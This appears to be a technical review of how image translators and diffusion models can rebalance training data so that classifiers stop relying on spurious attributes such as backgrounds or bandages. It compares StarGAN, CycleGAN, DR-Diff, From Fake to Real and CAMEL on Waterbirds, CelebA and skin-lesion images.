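Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2018), in *Sparsely Grouped Multi-task Generative Adversarial Networks for Facial Attribute Manipulation*, tested StarGAN on celebrity photographs where one attribute value was rare. Their training set had 8,494 faces labelled as having pale skin and 189,106 without. StarGAN exaggerated the change when making skin pale and barely changed pale faces when it was meant to remove the paleness. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator's attribute classifier, which tended to classify the rare pale faces as not pale. When a pale face is already classified that way, the generator receives little penalty for leaving it unchanged. The edits became clearer when they trained StarGAN on 8,494 faces of each kind.

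This experiment varied how common the attribute was, not how strongly it correlated with a label. It still shows that StarGAN's attribute classifier can learn the proportions of the training set and pass them on to the generator. When Zhang and colleagues trained StarGAN on gender, hair colour and pale skin together, pale skin also affected edits meant to change something else.

*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more recent example from ACE, a method that edits an image until a classifier changes its prediction and uses a diffusion model to keep the result realistic. When ACE made young faces old, it put dark patches on the chins of some women. Qiao and colleagues attribute the patches to a correlation between beards and age among the men. ACE has no StarGAN-style discriminator, but a classifier also guides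 its edits and can use one property to predict another. The evidence consists of selected pictures, with no count of how often the patches appeared.

### One translator per class

The most direct remedy is to train a separate translator for each class. A translator trained only on even digits has no examples of odd digits to learn from. All its training images have the same label, so the discriminator cannot use the label to recognise the attribute.

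How well this works depends on the translator. StarGAN's realism score compares translated images with real images of every attribute value. Among even digits, 99% of the real images are clean but only half of the translated ones are. The divergence between the two sets is still 0.193, and the generator can now reduce it only by making the zigzag weaker or less frequent. CycleGAN has a separate discriminator for each attribute value, so it compares even digits that have gained a zigzag only with real even digits that have one.

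CycleGAN's design is a disadvantage when the classes are not separated. A correct translator from clean to zigzag would produce 99% even digits, while 99% of the real zigzag images show odd digits. The table shows the divergence that a correct translator would produce under each arrangement.

| Training images | StarGAN | CycleGAN |
|---|---|---|
| All classes together | 0.193 | 0.637 |
| One translator per class | 0.193 | 0 |
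| All classes, equal numbers from each group | 0 | 0 |

Goel and colleagues trained separate CycleGANs for blond and non-blond people in the celebrity photographs, where hair colour was the label and gender was the attribute. Each model used 1,000 men and 1,000 women. Training was unstable, so they compared samples from several stages by eye and picked the best version.

The main drawback of training a separate translator for each class is that each one can learn about the attribute only from images of its own class. A translator for even digits has only 100 examples of a zigzag, although the training set contains another 9,900 on odd digits. In Waterbirds, a translator for waterbirds would have to learn what land looks like from 56 images. The number of translators also grows with the number of classes.

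### Equal numbers from every group

A shared translator avoids some of these problems if its training set contains every group equally often. An odd digit is then as likely to be clean as to have a zigzag, so the label shifts the log-odds by ln 1 = 0. The real images also have the same mix as a correct translator's output. Neither loss then favours changing the label, although neither prevents the translator from doing so.

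For the digits, Goel and colleagues trained CycleGAN on 100 images from each group, or 400 of the 20,000 available, and went through those 400 images 2,500 times. A small sample may be enough to learn a simple zigzag, but taking equal numbers from each group in Waterbirds would leave only 224 images for learning many kinds of landscape. A developer could keep all the images and draw the rare ones more often, but the discriminator might then memorise them, as a classifier can under resampling.

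Doubinsky, Audebert and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-attribute balanced sampling for disentangled GAN controls*, tested balancing on a different kind of editor. They used a GAN, already trained on celebrity faces, that turns a list of numbers into a face. To find the change in those numbers that adds glasses, they compared generated faces with and without glasses. In a random sample, most faces with glasses were old men and most without were young women, so the edit also changed age and gender. To balance the sample, they generated a million faces, labelled them with a classifier and drew 1,000 with about equal numbers of every combination of attributes.

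The edit's side effect on the gender score shrank from 0.34 to 0.07, and on the age score from −0.29 to −0.07. Its intended effect on glasses shrank less, from 0.39 to 0.32. Balancing may not account for the whole improvement, because Doubinsky and colleagues also changed how they calculated the edit. When a combination ran out of images, they either skipped it or reused its images. Results got worse gradually in both cases, but more slowly with reuse.

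Zhang and colleagues' model, SG-GAN, learns to classify the attribute from a balanced set of images. It uses the images that balancing leaves out, without their attribute values, only to learn what real faces look like. This should correct the attribute classifier, but the realism score is still trained on the original mix, so a correct translator's output would continue to look unusual.

### Giving the translator the label

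A developer can also give the generator the label to keep, along with the target attribute value, and add a loss that penalises the generator when a classifier no longer predicts that label from the translated image. One translator can then be trained on all the images.

The comparisons by Zhang and colleagues give some indirect support. They trained StarGAN on gender, smiling and hair colour together, so each target specified a person's gender and new hair colour. Gender and hair colour are strongly correlated in the celebrity photographs. About 94% of the blond people in Goel and colleagues' training set are women. After StarGAN changed the hair colour, a separate classifier identified the person's gender correctly in 99.4% of images, compared with 99.0% of real photographs. The figure was 91.4% for SG-GAN, which does not take the attribute values as an input, and 83.2% for ResidualGAN,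 an earlier model that learns one attribute at a time. The models also differ in other ways, so the extra input may not explain the whole gap.

The weakness of this remedy is that the label classifier can learn the same bias. If it is trained on the biased images, a zigzag again raises its log-odds that a digit is odd by 4.6. The generator could compensate by exaggerating the shape of an even digit or by fading the zigzag. Training the label classifier on equal numbers of images from every group would remove the shift, but it would have few distinct images of the rare groups to learn from.

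A penalty can also make the attribute harder to change. Qiao and colleagues separate the properties that determine the class they want to change from those merely correlated with it, then penalise changes in the correlated ones. As they strengthened the penalty, fewer edits changed the classifier's prediction. They conclude that many of the earlier successful edits had relied on the correlated properties.

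At its best setting, their method reduced unwanted changes only modestly. Its age edits altered an average of 5.33 other attributes per image, compared with 5.73 for ACE and 4.00 for another method, DiME. It was more successful than either at changing the predicted age.

When the label occupies a known part of the image, a developer can train the generator not to change those pixels. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, suggests adding a reconstruction loss for marked areas such as tumours. In Waterbirds, a similar loss could cover the bird's outline. Someone has to mark these areas in the images, and the loss is less useful when label and attribute affect the same pixels, as with the shade of cancerous tissue.

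### Correcting the training objective

Another option is to leave the training images unchanged and weight them differently. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (Sakurai and Yamanishi, 2026) does this for a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise in small steps. The model, DR-Diff, generates a new example from a requested label and attribute value instead of translating an existing one. The corresponding risk is that it produces the wrong class when the requested combination is rare.

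A diffusion model learns by predicting the noise ε that training has added to a real example. The usual correction multiplies the loss on each example by

w = P(label) / P(label | attribute)

For the digits, w would be 0.5/0.01 = 50 for an even digit with a zigzag and about 0.5 for a clean one. Training a new model with these weights is expensive, so DR-Diff starts with an existing model and trains it towards a corrected target:

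corrected target = ε_base + η w (ε − ε_base)

where ε_base is the existing model's prediction and η sets the size of the correction. Sakurai and Yamanishi call this "pseudo-doubly robust" because errors in one part matter less when the other is right. If the existing model already predicts the noise as well as possible, the average correction is zero whatever the weights. If the model is wrong but the weights are accurate, the correction still moves it in the right direction.

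The guarantee of improvement requires η times the largest weight to stay below 2, so η is set to 1 and the weights are capped at 1.9. On the digits, this cap would reduce the weight of a rare image from 99 times that of a common one to less than four times. The cap would remove much of the intended correction on data this biased.

Sakurai and Yamanishi tested DR-Diff on rare combinations in two artificial datasets, measuring the distance between generated and true examples. On the harder dataset, DR-Diff reduced the median distance from 4.79 to 3.66, about the same as the 3.77 from training a new model with weights. DR-Diff needed 40 extra passes through the data, compared with 100 to 200 for training from scratch. On the easier dataset, the distance barely changed, from 0.73 to 0.72.

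Training classifiers on DR-Diff's generated examples gave mixed results. For predicting who would pass the bar exam, DR-Diff reduced the gap in false-positive rates between white and non-white candidates from 0.51 to 0.44, while duplicating misclassified examples reduced it to 0.31. For detecting toxic comments, DR-Diff reduced the gap between comments that mentioned Black people and those that did not from 0.08 to 0.05, while duplication increased it to 0.12. These classifier results come from single runs, and none of the experiments used images, so the method's value for rebalancing images is still unknown.

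### When a group is empty

All these remedies have problems when one combination of label and attribute never occurs. In the skin cancer images that Goel and colleagues used, for example, none of the 1,843 malignant lesions has a coloured bandage.

A translator trained only on malignant lesions cannot learn to add a bandage, because none of its training images contain one. A translator shared by both classes can learn from the benign lesions that have bandages, but with this correlation it is most likely to change the label. Every lesion with a bandage in its training data is benign. The best attribute classifier would therefore predict no bandage whenever a lesion is clearly malignant, and the best discriminator would assign zero probability of being real to a malignant lesion with a bandage. Making the lesion look benign would lower both losses, and no training image would provide a counterexample.

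Balancing cannot help when a combination of label and attribute has no images to sample. The weight in DR-Diff would then require division by zero, and Sakurai and Yamanishi explicitly assume that every combination has some chance of occurring.

Goel and colleagues avoided the problem by translating only images of benign lesions. Some have bandages and some don't, so a translator can learn to add and remove bandages from these images alone. Removing bandages makes the benign images more like the malignant ones, which weakens the correlation. The classifier still never trains on a malignant lesion with a bandage.

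If the missing images are essential, a shared translator is most likely to work when the attribute and the label occupy different parts of the picture. An experiment by Cohen and colleagues gives some reason for optimism. Their model without a discriminator could translate healthy brains after training only on scans with tumours, probably because those scans also contained healthy tissue. It failed to translate tumours after training only on healthy brains. A shared translator has at least been trained on malignant lesions and bandages in separate images, and a reconstruction loss over the lesion could make it less likely to change the diagnosis.

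Collecting even a few real examples may be safer. Zhang and colleagues report satisfactory edits from SG-GAN with as few as 10 images of the rare attribute value. However, they judged the results by eye and on faces, where a subtle change matters less than in a tumour.

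## Generating a training set with a chosen attribute distribution

With a trained translator, a developer can build the new training set by sampling. The developer chooses a target distribution q(a), the share of images that should have each attribute value, and repeats four steps:

1. Take a real image x and its label y from the training set.
2. Draw a target value a from q(a), ignoring both the image and its label.
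3. Translate the image to that value, which gives G(x, a).
4. Train the classifier on the translated image with the original label y.

The random draw in step 2 breaks the correlation, so in Waterbirds, a gull over the sea and a sparrow in a forest have the same chance of getting a land background.

### Why the label and the attribute become independent

Let a₀ be the attribute value of the original image. Suppose the translator is perfect, meaning that when it translates images with label y from a₀ to a, the results look exactly like real images of the group (y, a). They then follow the distribution p(x | y, a), whatever a₀ was. To find how often the procedure produces label y, attribute a and image x, add up the ways of getting there from each original value:

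Σ p_train(y, a₀) q(a) p(x | y, a) = p_train(y) q(a) p(x | y, a)

Only the first factor depends on a₀, and summing it over a₀ gives p_train(y), the share of training images with label y. In the generated set, the share of images with label y and attribute a is therefore p_train(y) q(a), so the label and the attribute are independent. Waterbirds make up the same fraction of images on land as on water, so the background no longer helps to predict the bird.

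A perfect translator must keep the class, show the target value, and remove every sign of the original value. StarGAN's reconstruction loss works against the last requirement because it can reward hidden traces of the original background. That background matched the bird in 95% of the training images, so a classifier could learn to use these traces instead of the visible background. The traces would not help it on real photographs.

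The procedure also carries over properties that nobody recorded. If the real waterbirds on land were mostly ducks and those on water were mostly gulls, the procedure would produce many gulls in forests.

### The Waterbirds counts

The table shows the expected size of each group after one pass through the 4,795 training images, for three ways of sampling.

| Training set | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
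|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,498 | 184 | 56 | 1,057 |
| Backgrounds split evenly | 1,841 | 1,841 | 556 | 556 |
| Backgrounds as common as before | 2,729 | 953 | 825 | 288 |
| Backgrounds and labels split evenly | 1,199 | 1,199 | 1,199 | 1,199 |

With an even split, about 556 of the 1,113 waterbirds appear on land in one pass. If the developer draws new targets on every pass, about 97% of the waterbirds will have appeared on land after five passes. The classifier therefore learns what a waterbird on land looks like from nearly all 1,113 birds, whereas resampling would repeat the same 56.

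The labels are still unbalanced, with 3.3 landbirds for every waterbird, because the translator changes only the background. When the background is uninformative and the bird is hard to identify, a classifier trained on this set will tend to predict "landbird", which lowers its accuracy on both groups of waterbirds. To balance the labels as well, the developer can draw each waterbird image 3.3 times as often as each landbird image. Each waterbird then comes up about twice per pass, or once on each background.

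### Choosing the target distribution

Any q(a) that is the same for every label makes the label and attribute independent. The choice of q(a) determines how many examples the classifier gets with each attribute value. If 99% of the images were given land backgrounds, only about 11 waterbirds per pass would appear on water, and the classifier would have little opportunity to learn from that group.

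An even split is the usual choice when nobody knows where people will use the classifier, or when accuracy on every group matters equally. Wiles and colleagues drew attribute values uniformly, and their test sets were uniform too. If a developer knows that one hospital will supply 60% of future slides, giving that hospital 60% of the translated slides would be better for average accuracy than an even split.

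Sometimes the label and attribute will still be correlated when the classifier is used. Ducks are on water more often than sparrows are, so the background is some evidence of the species. A developer who cares only about average accuracy could keep part of the correlation by using a different target distribution for each label. The classifier would then do worse on ducks in unusual places, which is the failure that rebalancing is meant to prevent.

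### Keeping the originals and adding swapped copies

An early version of the method kept all the real images and added translated ones. In *Contrastive Examples for Addressing the Tyranny of the Majority*, Sharmanska, Hendricks and colleagues (2020) translated each image to every attribute value it lacked and gave each copy its original's label. They wanted classifiers that treat demographic groups alike. In Waterbirds, this would produce a training set of 9,590 images, with 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds on each background.

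The experiment used celebrity photographs, with smiling as the label and gender and age as the attributes. StarGAN made three copies of each face, one with the gender changed, one with the age changed and one with both changed. A face-recognition network, already trained on other photographs, turned every image into a list of features, and a linear classifier learned to predict smiling from those features.

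Sharmanska and colleagues compared this with two alternatives that use only real images. One gives more weight to combinations of label and attribute that are rarer than they would be if the two were independent. The other adds, for each face, a similar face with the same label and a different gender or age. They report error rates for each demographic group, from which readers can calculate worst-group accuracy.

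| Training data | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 89.71% | 79.69% |
| Original photographs and StarGAN copies | 88.94% | 84.99% |
| Original photographs and similar real faces | 88.78% | 85.07% |
| Original photographs, reweighted | 89.32% | 85.65% |

The StarGAN copies helped the worst group by about five points, but reweighting did at least as well and reduced average accuracy less. The results have no error margins, so the small differences between the three remedies may be noise. The conditions also favoured reweighting, because with about 180,000 training photographs the rare groups were probably large enough to represent well, and a linear classifier on fixed features has less capacity to memorise them than a full network.

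A test on another collection of faces gave a similar result. The task was to sort people into seven age groups, with skin colour as the attribute. StarGAN copies reduced the average difference in true positive rates between light and dark skin from 1.55 to 1.13 percentage points, and reweighting reduced it to 0.98. Accuracy stayed at about 70%.

Unlike reweighting, image translation can also be used to check predictions at test time. Sharmanska and colleagues translated the test photographs and accepted the classifier's prediction only when it was the same for all four versions of a face. This left 86% of the photographs, and the classifier was right on 94.15% of those. This accuracy is not directly comparable with the others, because the excluded faces were probably harder to classify.

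### When signs of the generator become a cue

Mixing real and translated images can introduce a new correlation. Suppose a developer keeps all the real Waterbirds images and translates only enough to fill the rare groups, moving 3,314 landbirds to water and 1,001 waterbirds to land. Each kind of bird is then equally common on both backgrounds, but the balance disappears if the classifier can tell real images from translated ones. The table gives the share of waterbirds among the images of each type.

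| Images | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| All | 23% | 23% |
| Real | 1.6% | 85% |
| Translated | 100% | 0% |

A classifier could predict "waterbird" for real images with water and translated images with land, and "landbird" for the rest. It would be right on 97.4% of this training set without using the bird, compared with 95% from the background alone on the original data. After deployment, every photograph is real, so the rule reduces to predicting the bird from the background.

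The swapped copies in Sharmanska and colleagues' method have the same weakness. If the method were applied to Waterbirds, the bird would appear on its usual background in 95% of the real images and 5% of the translated ones. The fixed features in their experiment may have kept the classifier from detecting the generator's traces, but a network trained on the pixels could detect them.

*From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) proves that adding generated images cannot fully remove this cue from a dataset where different labels have different majority attribute values. Among the real images, the proportion of waterbirds on each background stays the same no matter how many generated images the developer adds. The theorem assumes that a classifier can distinguish real images from generated ones and that the real images keep their original proportions. It shows that the cue exists,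 but experiments are needed to determine whether a network uses it.

Methods that find rare groups without recorded attributes could have the same problem. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) clusters the images, uses the clusters in place of attribute values, and generates new images for the underrepresented parts of the training set. If most of the rare examples are generated and most of the common ones are real, traces left by the generator could again help to predict the label.

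### Translating every image

The simplest way to avoid the cue is to train only on translated images. Wiles and colleagues did this, drawing one target value at random for each image and using no real images to train the classifier. (Their paper defines α as the synthetic share but gives it as 1 in one appendix and 0 in another, although both describe the same setting.)

Images whose target equals their original value also need to go through the translator. With an even split, half the Waterbirds images would be assigned the background they already have. Leaving those images untouched would save computation, but 95% of them would show a bird on its usual background, and all the translated images would have changed backgrounds. The classifier could then still use the background to predict the bird.

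The disadvantage is that the classifier never trains on a real photograph. If the translator blurs feathers or produces unnatural colours in every training image, the classifier could be less accurate on real birds.

### Pretraining on generated images

*From Fake to Real* trains the classifier first on generated images, with equal numbers from every group, and then on the original real images. Because neither stage mixes generated and real images, the classifier cannot use the difference between them to predict the label.

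Qraitem and colleagues generated their images from scratch with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, using prompts that named the attribute and the class. They compared their method with two ways of mixing real and generated images. One adds generated images to the smaller groups until all groups are the same size. The other adds a balanced generated set to the unbalanced real one, an approach they trace to Sharmanska and colleagues and to Ramaswamy's *Fair Attribute Classification Through Latent Space De-Biasing* (2021). All three methods used the same number of generated images.

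The following results are for SpuCo Animals, where the classes are large dogs, small dogs, landbirds and waterbirds, and the attribute is the background. They are averages over four versions of the dataset, in which 95% to 99.9% of the images in each class had that class's usual background.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy | Average over groups |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 30.6% | 68.1% |
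| Generated only | 51.2% | 77.0% |
| Real plus a balanced generated set | 48.9% | 76.8% |
| Real, with the smaller groups filled | 59.5% | 75.6% |
| Real, then generated | 59.6% | 82.8% |
| Generated, then real | 72.6% | 83.4% |

Training on the two sources separately did not by itself produce the full gain. When the classifier trained on real images first and generated images last, its worst-group accuracy was no better than when the smaller groups were filled. Part of the benefit therefore comes from finishing on real images, which adapts the classifier to the photographs it will classify in use.

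Some evidence also suggests that the mixed classifiers used the generator's traces. Their internal representations of real and generated images formed two separate clusters, whereas the representations lay closer together after training in stages. On generated test images, the classifier trained with filled groups reached 68.7% accuracy on its worst group, compared with 89.2% for the classifier trained in stages. One would expect this lower accuracy if the classifier had also learned a misleading rule for generated images from the mixture.

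An experiment on celebrity faces, with smiling as the label and gender as the attribute, isolates the effect of the target distribution. It kept the real training images the same and varied the gender distribution of the generated ones.

| Generated images used for pretraining | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.9% |
| Same correlation as the real images | 69.6% |
| Gender left out of the description | 77.6% |
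| Equal numbers from every group | 82.3% |

Pretraining on generated faces improved results by almost 11 points even when they had the same bias as the real ones, and balancing them added another 13. When the description did not mention gender, Stable Diffusion produced its own imbalance. Pretraining on that set worked better than copying the bias of the real faces, but the result was nearly five points below that of the balanced set.

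The real images in the second stage are still biased, so the classifier can relearn the old correlation. Using group DRO or resampling instead of ordinary training in that stage raised average worst-group accuracy across all three datasets by about three points, from 70.3%. Qraitem and colleagues did not test StarGAN translations, which keep much of the original photograph and may leave different traces.

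### Mixing resampled and translated images

A developer can also train on both sources at once, as long as each is balanced separately. Wiles and colleagues write this mixture as

p_aug = (1 − α) p_resampled + α p_generated

where p_resampled is the distribution of real images after resampling, p_generated is the distribution of generated images, and α is the synthetic share. Both parts have the same desired mix of labels and attributes. The theorem in *From Fake to Real* does not apply, because resampling changes the proportions of the real images. Even a classifier that could identify every translated image would learn nothing about the label from the background or the source.

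The label proportions must also match between the resampled and translated images. If half of the resampled images showed waterbirds but only 23% of the translated ones did, generator artifacts would be evidence for "landbird". The translated images must also include the common groups, such as landbirds on land, since otherwise those groups would have no translated images to balance the real ones.

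Qraitem and colleagues' experiments provide some support for this approach. They mixed the balanced generated set with the unbalanced real set and applied remedies such as resampling and group DRO, treating each combination of label, attribute and source as a separate group. Average worst-group accuracy across their datasets rose from 52.6% to 69.0%, close to the 70.3% from training in stages without these remedies. Most of the disadvantage of mixing disappeared once the training method took the source into account.

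Raising the synthetic share α reduces the repetition of real images but exposes the classifier to more of the translator's mistakes, including failed swaps. With equal groups, each real image of a waterbird on land appears about 21 times per pass at α = 0, about 11 times at α = 0.5, and about twice at α = 0.9.

The best value of α depends on the generator. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) tested different ratios on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Adding more generated images raised accuracy when they closely resembled the real ones. However, the generator had learned from a separate set of photographs, so its images could contain information missing from the classifier's training set. A translator trained on the 4,795 Waterbirds images has no such extra source.

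Small groups would benefit most from more images, but they also give a generator the least to learn from. *When Generative Augmentation Hurts* (2026) found that adding GAN images could increase a classifier's bias against very rare classes. The results point to a threshold between 20 and 50 real images per class, below which the GAN images did harm. The study concerns rare classes, not attribute swaps, and a translator can learn about land from the 3,498 landbirds as well as the 56 waterbirds. The finding is still a reason to compare several values of α, including zero, using validation images from every group.

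Adding more images may not be enough, even when they are varied. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) used a diffusion model to repaint everything outside the bird's outline in each Waterbirds training image. This gave every image four new versions with backgrounds such as lakes, mountains and forests, all with the original label. Training on these images with group DRO reached 89.6% accuracy on the worst group, slightly below the 91.6% they list for group DRO without generated images. Accuracy rose to 92.5% when they first trained the network to represent different versions of the same bird similarly. This step uses the link between each image and its generated versions, as well as the images themselves.

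## Penalising different predictions on an image and its translations

In CAMEL (CycleGAN Augmented Model Patching), Goel and colleagues translate each training image to every attribute value found in its class, and the classifier's loss penalises differences between its predictions on these versions. If a classifier predicts "waterbird" for a gull over the sea and "landbird" for the same gull in a forest, it must be using the background, provided the translator did not change the bird.

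### The two consistency losses

Let f(x) be the list of class probabilities that the classifier gives for image x, and let x̃_a be the translation of x to attribute value a. If the class has k attribute values, the average prediction over the translations is

m = (1/k) Σ_a f(x̃_a)

One of these translations keeps the original's attribute value, so a photo of a gull over the sea gets a new version over the sea as well as one in a forest.

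CAMEL measures disagreement with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p ln(p/q), where the sum runs over the classes. It is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. The two losses are:

- **Self-consistency**, L_self = (1/k) Σ_a KL(f(x̃_a) ‖ m), which compares the translations with one another.
- **Translation consistency**, L_trans = KL(f(x) ‖ m), which compares the real image with its translations.

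The total consistency loss is half their sum, averaged over the training images:

L_con = ½ E[L_self + L_trans]

Here is an example with invented probabilities.

| Version of the gull | Waterbird | Landbird | Divergence from m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, over the sea | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.333 |
| Translated, over the sea | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.226 |
| Translated, in a forest | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.184 |
| Average of the translations, m | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |

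L_self is the average of 0.226 and 0.184, or 0.205. L_trans is 0.333, and half their sum is 0.269. Goel and colleagues gave the consistency loss a weight of 100 on Waterbirds, so this gull would add 26.9 to the objective. The ordinary classification loss on the real photograph is only −ln 0.95, or 0.05. The classifier already classifies that photograph correctly, but the penalty still pushes it strongly to change.

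Translation consistency matters when the classifier can recognise generated images. If it gave both translations a 50% probability of "waterbird" and the real photograph 95%, self-consistency would be perfect, but L_trans would be 0.49. L_trans therefore discourages the classifier from using artefacts the generator leaves in images as a cue.

Neither loss uses the label. A classifier that gave the gull a 30% probability of "waterbird" in every version of the image would have a consistency penalty of zero, so CAMEL needs another loss to reward correct answers.

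### The group objective

Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group in the whole dataset. CAMEL instead finds the worst group within each class and averages over the classes:

L_group = average over y of [max over a of the average loss on group (y, a)]

Suppose the loss is 0.9 for waterbirds on land, 0.2 for waterbirds on water, 0.6 for landbirds on water and 0.1 for landbirds on land. Group DRO's objective is 0.9, and improving on landbirds would not change it. CAMEL's objective is the average of 0.9 and 0.6, or 0.75, so reducing the loss on the harder background for either kind of bird lowers it.

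The full objective is L_group + λ L_con, where λ is the weight of the consistency loss.

### What the theorem guarantees

Goel and colleagues support the method with a theorem about how much the predictions depend on the attribute. They assume that every image belongs to a coupled set, with one image from each group of its class. The images in a set share everything relevant to the class and differ only in the attribute. For the gull, the set would contain one photograph of it over the sea and one of it in a forest.

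The theorem concerns the mutual information I(Ŷ; A | [X]). Ŷ is a class drawn from the classifier's predicted probabilities, A is the attribute, and [X] is the coupled set. This quantity measures how much the attribute reveals about the prediction once the coupled set is known. With two attribute values, it equals the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predictions on the two true images, so it is at most 0.693. The theorem gives an upper bound:

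I(Ŷ; A | [X]) ≤ E[(√L_self + √L_gen,1 + √L_gen,2)²]

L_gen,1 and L_gen,2 are the generator's losses for the two attribute values. They measure how well the best possible discriminator could tell a translated image from the true one.

The proof compares four images in a chain: the true gull in a forest, its generated version, the generated gull over the sea, and the true gull over the sea. The square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence behaves like a distance, so the predictions at the two ends can't be further apart than the three steps combined. Self-consistency limits the middle step, and the generator's losses limit the first and last steps because predictions computed from two images can't be easier to tell apart than the images themselves.

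The assumption of coupled sets suits Waterbirds, whose birds are pasted onto backgrounds. It suits faces less clearly, since there is no single correct male version of a particular woman. Goel and colleagues also assume that every image in a coupled set is equally likely. They acknowledge that this usually won't hold in the training data, and apply the assumption to a test setting where the groups are equally common.

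The discriminator in the theorem must also examine pairs of images. An ordinary CycleGAN discriminator examines one image at a time, so it can't detect that a gull has become a different realistic bird. Goel and colleagues describe a discriminator that takes pairs but used the original CycleGAN in their experiments, so they neither trained on nor measured the generator losses in the bound.

The bound is useful only if the generator losses are small. If self-consistency were perfect and both generator losses equalled L, the bound would be (2√L)² = 4L. This is below the maximum possible dependence of 0.693 only if L is below about 0.173. A discriminator that could always pick out the translated image would give L = 0.693 and a bound of 2.77, which is well above the maximum and so uninformative.

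Even a tight bound would not guarantee an accurate classifier. A classifier that gave every image a 50% probability of "waterbird" would not depend on the background and would have zero consistency loss. The theorem supports using the consistency loss to reduce reliance on the attribute, but accuracy has to come from the group objective and from translations that preserve the label.

Goel and colleagues measured a related kind of dependence in the digit experiment. They trained a small additional classifier to detect the zigzag from the main classifier's internal features and the class. The estimated information was 0.67 for ordinary training, 0.33 for group DRO and 0.02 for CAMEL. These are lower bounds on the dependence, because a better detector might find more, but the differences between methods are large.

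### Results against group DRO

Goel and colleagues chose settings by worst-group accuracy on validation images, then trained each method three times. The table gives the average worst-group accuracy on the test images, with one standard deviation.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | CAMEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 71.47 ± 1.50% | 93.31 ± 1.30% | 97.77 ± 0.42% |
| CelebA | 62.22 ± 6.83% | 82.20 ± 3.13% | 83.90 ± 1.31% |
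| Waterbirds | 72.71 ± 2.36% | 83.81 ± 0.39% | 89.12 ± 0.36% |

On the digits, CAMEL reduced the worst group's error rate to about a third of group DRO's. The zigzag is easy to add and remove and leaves most of the digit visible, so the digits are close to a best case for translation.

The CelebA task is to classify people in celebrity photographs as blond or not blond, with gender as the spurious attribute. Goel and colleagues strengthened the correlation by keeping only 4,054 of the 71,629 non-blond women in the training set. The training set also has 66,874 non-blond men, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men, so the rarer gender makes up about 6% of each class. CAMEL's 1.7-point lead over group DRO on the worst group is within the spread between runs. Blond men are the worst group for both methods, and the test set contains only 180 of them, so the lead amounts to about three photographs.

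The Waterbirds result is much clearer. CAMEL's accuracy was between 89% and 91% on all four groups, whereas group DRO's ranged from 83.81% to 94.46%. But accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98.92% with ordinary training to 90.84% with CAMEL. CAMEL has the highest average accuracy on the evenly split test set, but when the groups are weighted by their training shares, its average is 90.5%, compared with 93.5% for group DRO and 96.8% for ordinary training.

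The lead on Waterbirds also depends on the baseline. Idrissi and colleagues reached 89.1% by subsampling alone, though differences in image preparation and tuning make the two results hard to compare directly.

The published figures also contain small errors. CAMEL's average accuracy on the digits is given as 97.55% and its worst-group accuracy as 97.77%, but an average can't be lower than the accuracy on the worst group. On CelebA, its accuracy on blond men is given as 83.53%, which is lower than its reported worst-group accuracy. These errors don't affect the large differences on the digits and Waterbirds, but they are another reason not to rely on the small difference on CelebA.

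### Skin cancer images

Goel and colleagues also tested CAMEL on the skin cancer images, which come from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). About half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones have a coloured bandage. CAMEL translated only the benign images, so the consistency loss penalised the classifier when adding or removing a bandage changed its prediction for a benign lesion.

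| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy on malignant images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 65.59% | 65.59% | 92.48% |
| Group DRO | 64.97% | 64.97% | 89.50% |
| CAMEL | 77.45% | 78.86% | 92.47% |

CAMEL raised worst-group accuracy by almost 12 points, but its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was no better than with ordinary training. AUROC is the chance that a classifier gives a random malignant image a higher cancer score than a random benign one. Much of CAMEL's gain may therefore come from predicting "malignant" more often.

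CAMEL's worst-group accuracy fits this explanation. It is lower than CAMEL's accuracy on malignant images, so in at least one run CAMEL must have done worse on a group of benign images, whereas ordinary training had its lowest accuracy on malignant ones. A developer might therefore get part of the same gain by lowering the score at which the ordinary classifier reports cancer.

Goel and colleagues' appendix also labels these figures as validation results. If that label is correct, they chose the settings and measured accuracy on the same images, which would bias the reported accuracy somewhat upward.

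The table lacks the group that matters most for the bandage problem, because the test set has no malignant lesions with bandages either. Goel and colleagues created some by pasting bandages onto malignant images. They show a picture in which the ordinary classifier focuses on the bandage and CAMEL focuses on the lesion, but they give no accuracy for these images.

### Other generators with and without the extra losses

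CAMEL adds translated images and a consistency loss to group DRO and also changes the group objective, so the main results can't show how much each change contributes. An appendix helps separate their effects with results for classifiers trained on generated images in the ordinary way, and then with the other two changes added. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Generator | Dataset | Ordinary training with generated images | With the consistency loss and group objective |
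|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | Waterbirds | 76.88% | 89.12% |
| Augmented CycleGAN | Waterbirds | 63.12% | 84.87% |
| DAGAN | Waterbirds | 73.12% | Not tested |
| StarGAN v2 | CelebA | 65.91% | 80.68% |

Augmented CycleGAN can produce several translations of one image, and DAGAN is a separate GAN-based augmentation method. Ordinary training, without generated images, reached 72.71% on Waterbirds and 62.22% on CelebA. CycleGAN and StarGAN v2 each improved on ordinary training by about four points, DAGAN made almost no difference, and Augmented CycleGAN reduced accuracy by almost ten points.

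Adding the two losses produced much larger gains of 12 to 22 points, but StarGAN v2 with both losses was still slightly worse than group DRO, which reached 82.20% on CelebA without a translator. Goel and colleagues used a ready-made StarGAN v2 model, so its images do not show what a translator trained on this biased dataset would produce.

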